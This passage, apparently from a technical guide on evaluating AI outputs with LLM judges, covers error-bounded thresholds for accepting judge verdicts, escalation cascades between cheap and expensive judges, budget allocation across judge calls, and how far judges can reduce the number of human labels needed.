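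To find λ, the team starts near 1 and counts how many labelled items the judge would decide and how many of those verdicts are wrong. It then uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from these counts. The team lowers λ and repeats the calculation until the limit exceeds α, then keeps the last value of λ for which it did not.

With α and δ both at 0.1, a judge that decides 200 labelled items passes if it is wrong on at most 14 of them, or 7%. The limit is below 10% to allow for chance. A judge that makes no errors still has to decide at least 22 labelled items to pass.

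The guarantee assumes that the labelled items and the new ones are independent draws from the same population, so it no longer holds if the product, its users or the models under evaluation change. It also applies only to the average error rate over accepted items, and the rate on one type of question can be much higher than α.

The guarantee holds even with a poor measure of confidence, but the judge then decides few items. Jung and colleagues found that the probabilities models assign to their own verdicts are far too high. Instead, they prompt the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo judging chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095.

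Their full system tries Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 Turbo, with a separate threshold for each. On pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled items and a target of 90% agreement, it met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, and the two cheaper judges supplied over half of the accepted verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo alone, with λ chosen from the observed error rate and no allowance for chance, met the target in 47.5% of splits.

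The system accepted a verdict on only 55.7% of the summary pairs. If people graded the other 44.3% at $2 each, the price assumed in the previous section, the average cost would be 89 cents per item. On chatbot conversations, where the target was 80%, the system accepted a verdict on 79.1%.

Leaving out the undecided items can distort a comparison between models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that abstaining introduces its own bias if it is related to how well the graded model performs. For example, if judges are unsure mostly about one model's hardest answers, that model's score will be based on its easier ones.

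The assumption of independent items fails in many evaluations of AI agents because many agents attempt the same tasks. In one case in Ni (2026), *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, a guarantee based on this assumption would let a judge decide 98% of the results, but the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resamples of the tasks. Ni's alternative, which resamples whole tasks when setting the threshold, was valid in every setting tested and let a small trained judge decide 30% to 59% of the results with a 10% error limit. Methods with a strict guarantee for grouped items couldn't support any automation with a realistic number of tasks.

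### A recent cascade

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests escalation with current models. Jev, the judge that returns only probabilities, grades every item, and GPT-6 Astra also grades the items where Jev's highest probability is below a threshold. Jev costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12.18. The researchers fixed the threshold in advance and tested it on 1,610 new pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The system escalated 31% of the pairs, cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone and was 0.9 points more accurate.

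The saving depends heavily on the task. On RewardBench, the system escalated 25% of pairs. On JudgeBench, where Jev alone was 12 points less accurate than GPT-6, it escalated 65%. On two new sets of correctness questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but escalated 74% of pairs, so it saved only about a quarter of the cost.

Escalating only low-confidence cases again misses confident errors. When Jev judged each pair in a single order, between 12% and 21% of its errors on preference pairs had a confidence of at least 0.9. Low confidence was also a less reliable sign of error when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style.

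As with Jung and colleagues' method, allowing for chance mattered when setting the threshold. With about 100 labels from the team's own task, choosing the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it by a cautious lower limit on accuracy cut the risk to about 5%.

A team can sometimes choose a judge for each item by task, without a confidence check. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and checking answers against supplied evidence, but 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. *Reasoning Is Not Free* compared judges with and without step-by-step reasoning and found a similar split between tasks. Reasoning substantially improved verdicts on mathematics and code, but on simpler tasks it helped little or even made them worse.

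### Spreading a fixed budget over items

Once a team has chosen its judges, it can decide how many times to run them on each item. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, give more runs to items whose scores vary most. If the scores for item i have variance σᵢ² and the budget is B calls, the largest error of any average score is roughly proportional to

√(Σσᵢ² / B)

Suppose the team can make 100 calls to score ten answers. Scores for eight of the answers have a variance of 0.5, and scores for the other two have a variance of 3. If every answer gets 10 calls, the average scores for the two high-variance answers have a standard error of 0.55. If each low-variance answer gets 5 calls and each high-variance answer gets 30, every average has a standard error of 0.32. Giving every answer 30 calls would result in the same maximum standard error but take 300 calls.

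The variances are unknown beforehand, so the method estimates them as scores arrive and adjusts the remaining runs. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, it had a significantly smaller worst-case error than equal allocation with the same budget.

This helps a team that needs a reliable score for every answer, for instance to filter training data, but it doesn't make a benchmark average more precise. In the example, the mean over all ten answers has a standard error of 0.10 under either plan, because the gain in precision on the two unstable answers exactly offsets the loss on the eight stable ones.

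Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to several judges with different prices and different amounts of noise on each item. Their method weights each score by the inverse of its variance, 1/σ², so a judge with four times the variance gets a quarter of the weight. For a single item, the judge with the lowest product of price and variance therefore gives the most precision per dollar. A judge that costs $0.001 with a variance of 4 has a product of 0.004, while one that costs $0.02 with a variance of 1 has a product of 0.02. Calling the noisier judge repeatedly gives five times as much precision per dollar here, but the other judge may give more on a different item.

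Lee and colleagues prove that their method, which estimates the variances, does almost as well as one that knows them, and that no method can do substantially better. Their method also did better than equal allocation on HelpSteer2 and on simulated data. But weighting by variance is right only if every judge's scores average out to the true value, since calling a judge repeatedly doesn't remove its bias.

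### More judges or more human labels

A team can remove the bias from an average by spending some of the money on human labels. It takes the judge's pass rate over all items and adds the average difference between label and verdict on a random labelled sample. Dorner and colleagues calculated how many labels this saves. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels, and judge verdicts are plentiful, the team needs at least

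(1 − ρ²) × the number of labels it would need without a judge

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge correctly grades 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, is 0.39, and 610 labels combined with the judge's verdicts estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 labels alone.

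The main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts the team buys. This is because ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts match the labels at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. The proof covers pass/fail scores, items drawn at random, and any unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels. The same limit applies to a panel's majority verdict if it is no more accurate than the graded model.

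In experiments on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, using the judges' pass/fail verdicts gave a saving of less than a factor of two, except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The saving was often far smaller. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but to no more than a factor of two when the graded model was stronger than the judge. Larger savings are possible when grading a task is much easier than doing it.

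Skipping the human labels is riskier still. Dorner and colleagues show that on two-choice questions a judge can rank models in exactly the reverse of their true order. This happens when every graded model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, so each extra correct answer lowers a model's score.

High agreement with people doesn't ensure that a judge saves labels either. A judge that passes outputs at random can match most human labels if nearly all the outputs are good, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge whose kappa with people is below about 0.41. At a kappa of 0.43, ρ² is about 0.2, and the judge saves at most a fifth of the labels. The same paper sets a minimum of 15 labels for the correction. It also recommends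 tuning the judge's prompt on items outside the labelled sample, because tuning on that sample hides some of the judge's errors.

A panel of models can agree with a human majority more often than one person does and still be less useful. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find the sentence pairs in grammar benchmarks that a group of people would reject. On the English set, a panel of three models matched the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, compared with 86.9% for one person. But the panel found only 11% of the pairs that needed rejecting, while one person found 47%. On a French set, the panel was about as useful as one person, and no model or panel in the study was more useful than that.

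Deciding whether to use a judge at all also requires labels, and some items need labels from more than one person. SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a research paper, reports that when pairs of annotators shared only 5% of items, the decision whether to deploy a judge was wrong 25% of the time. The choice of the best of ten judges was wrong 65% of the time, compared with 90% for a random pick. The summary recommends an overlap of about 25% for judges that aren't close to the pass mark, and adds that placing the shared labels in the most informative groups of items can halve the number of good judges rejected by mistake.

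The number of items two people have both labelled matters as well as the percentage they agree on. If they agree on 80% of 50 shared items, the 95% interval is about 11 points either way, and with 250 items it is about 5. The test in *AltRA-Test* can validate a judge when different people have labelled different items, but it still needs consistent labels. *AltRA-Test* recommends it only where agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that level a judge that ignores the items may start to pass.

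A team can compare the value of another judge with that of more labels, because the number of labels needed is proportional to R(S), the squared error that remains after using the judges' verdicts. Suppose a team has 300 labels and one judge for 10,000 answers, with the 90% accuracies from the earlier example. A second judge would cost $90 at $0.009 per call, enough to buy 45 more labels at $2 each. The table shows how many labels the team would need to get the same precision without any judge.

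| Next $90 | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|
| Unspent | 492 |
| 45 more labels | 566 |
| Second judge, a copy of the first | 492 |
| Second judge, error correlation 0.5 | 601 |
| Second judge, independent errors | 1,067 |

If their errors are independent, the two judges together are more accurate at grading than the model is at answering, so the twofold limit no longer applies. The second judge is a better buy than the labels as long as the error correlation is below about 0.6, as it was for most pairs in Kohli's panel. Running the second judge on the 300 items the team has already labelled would give an estimate of the correlation and costs $2.70.
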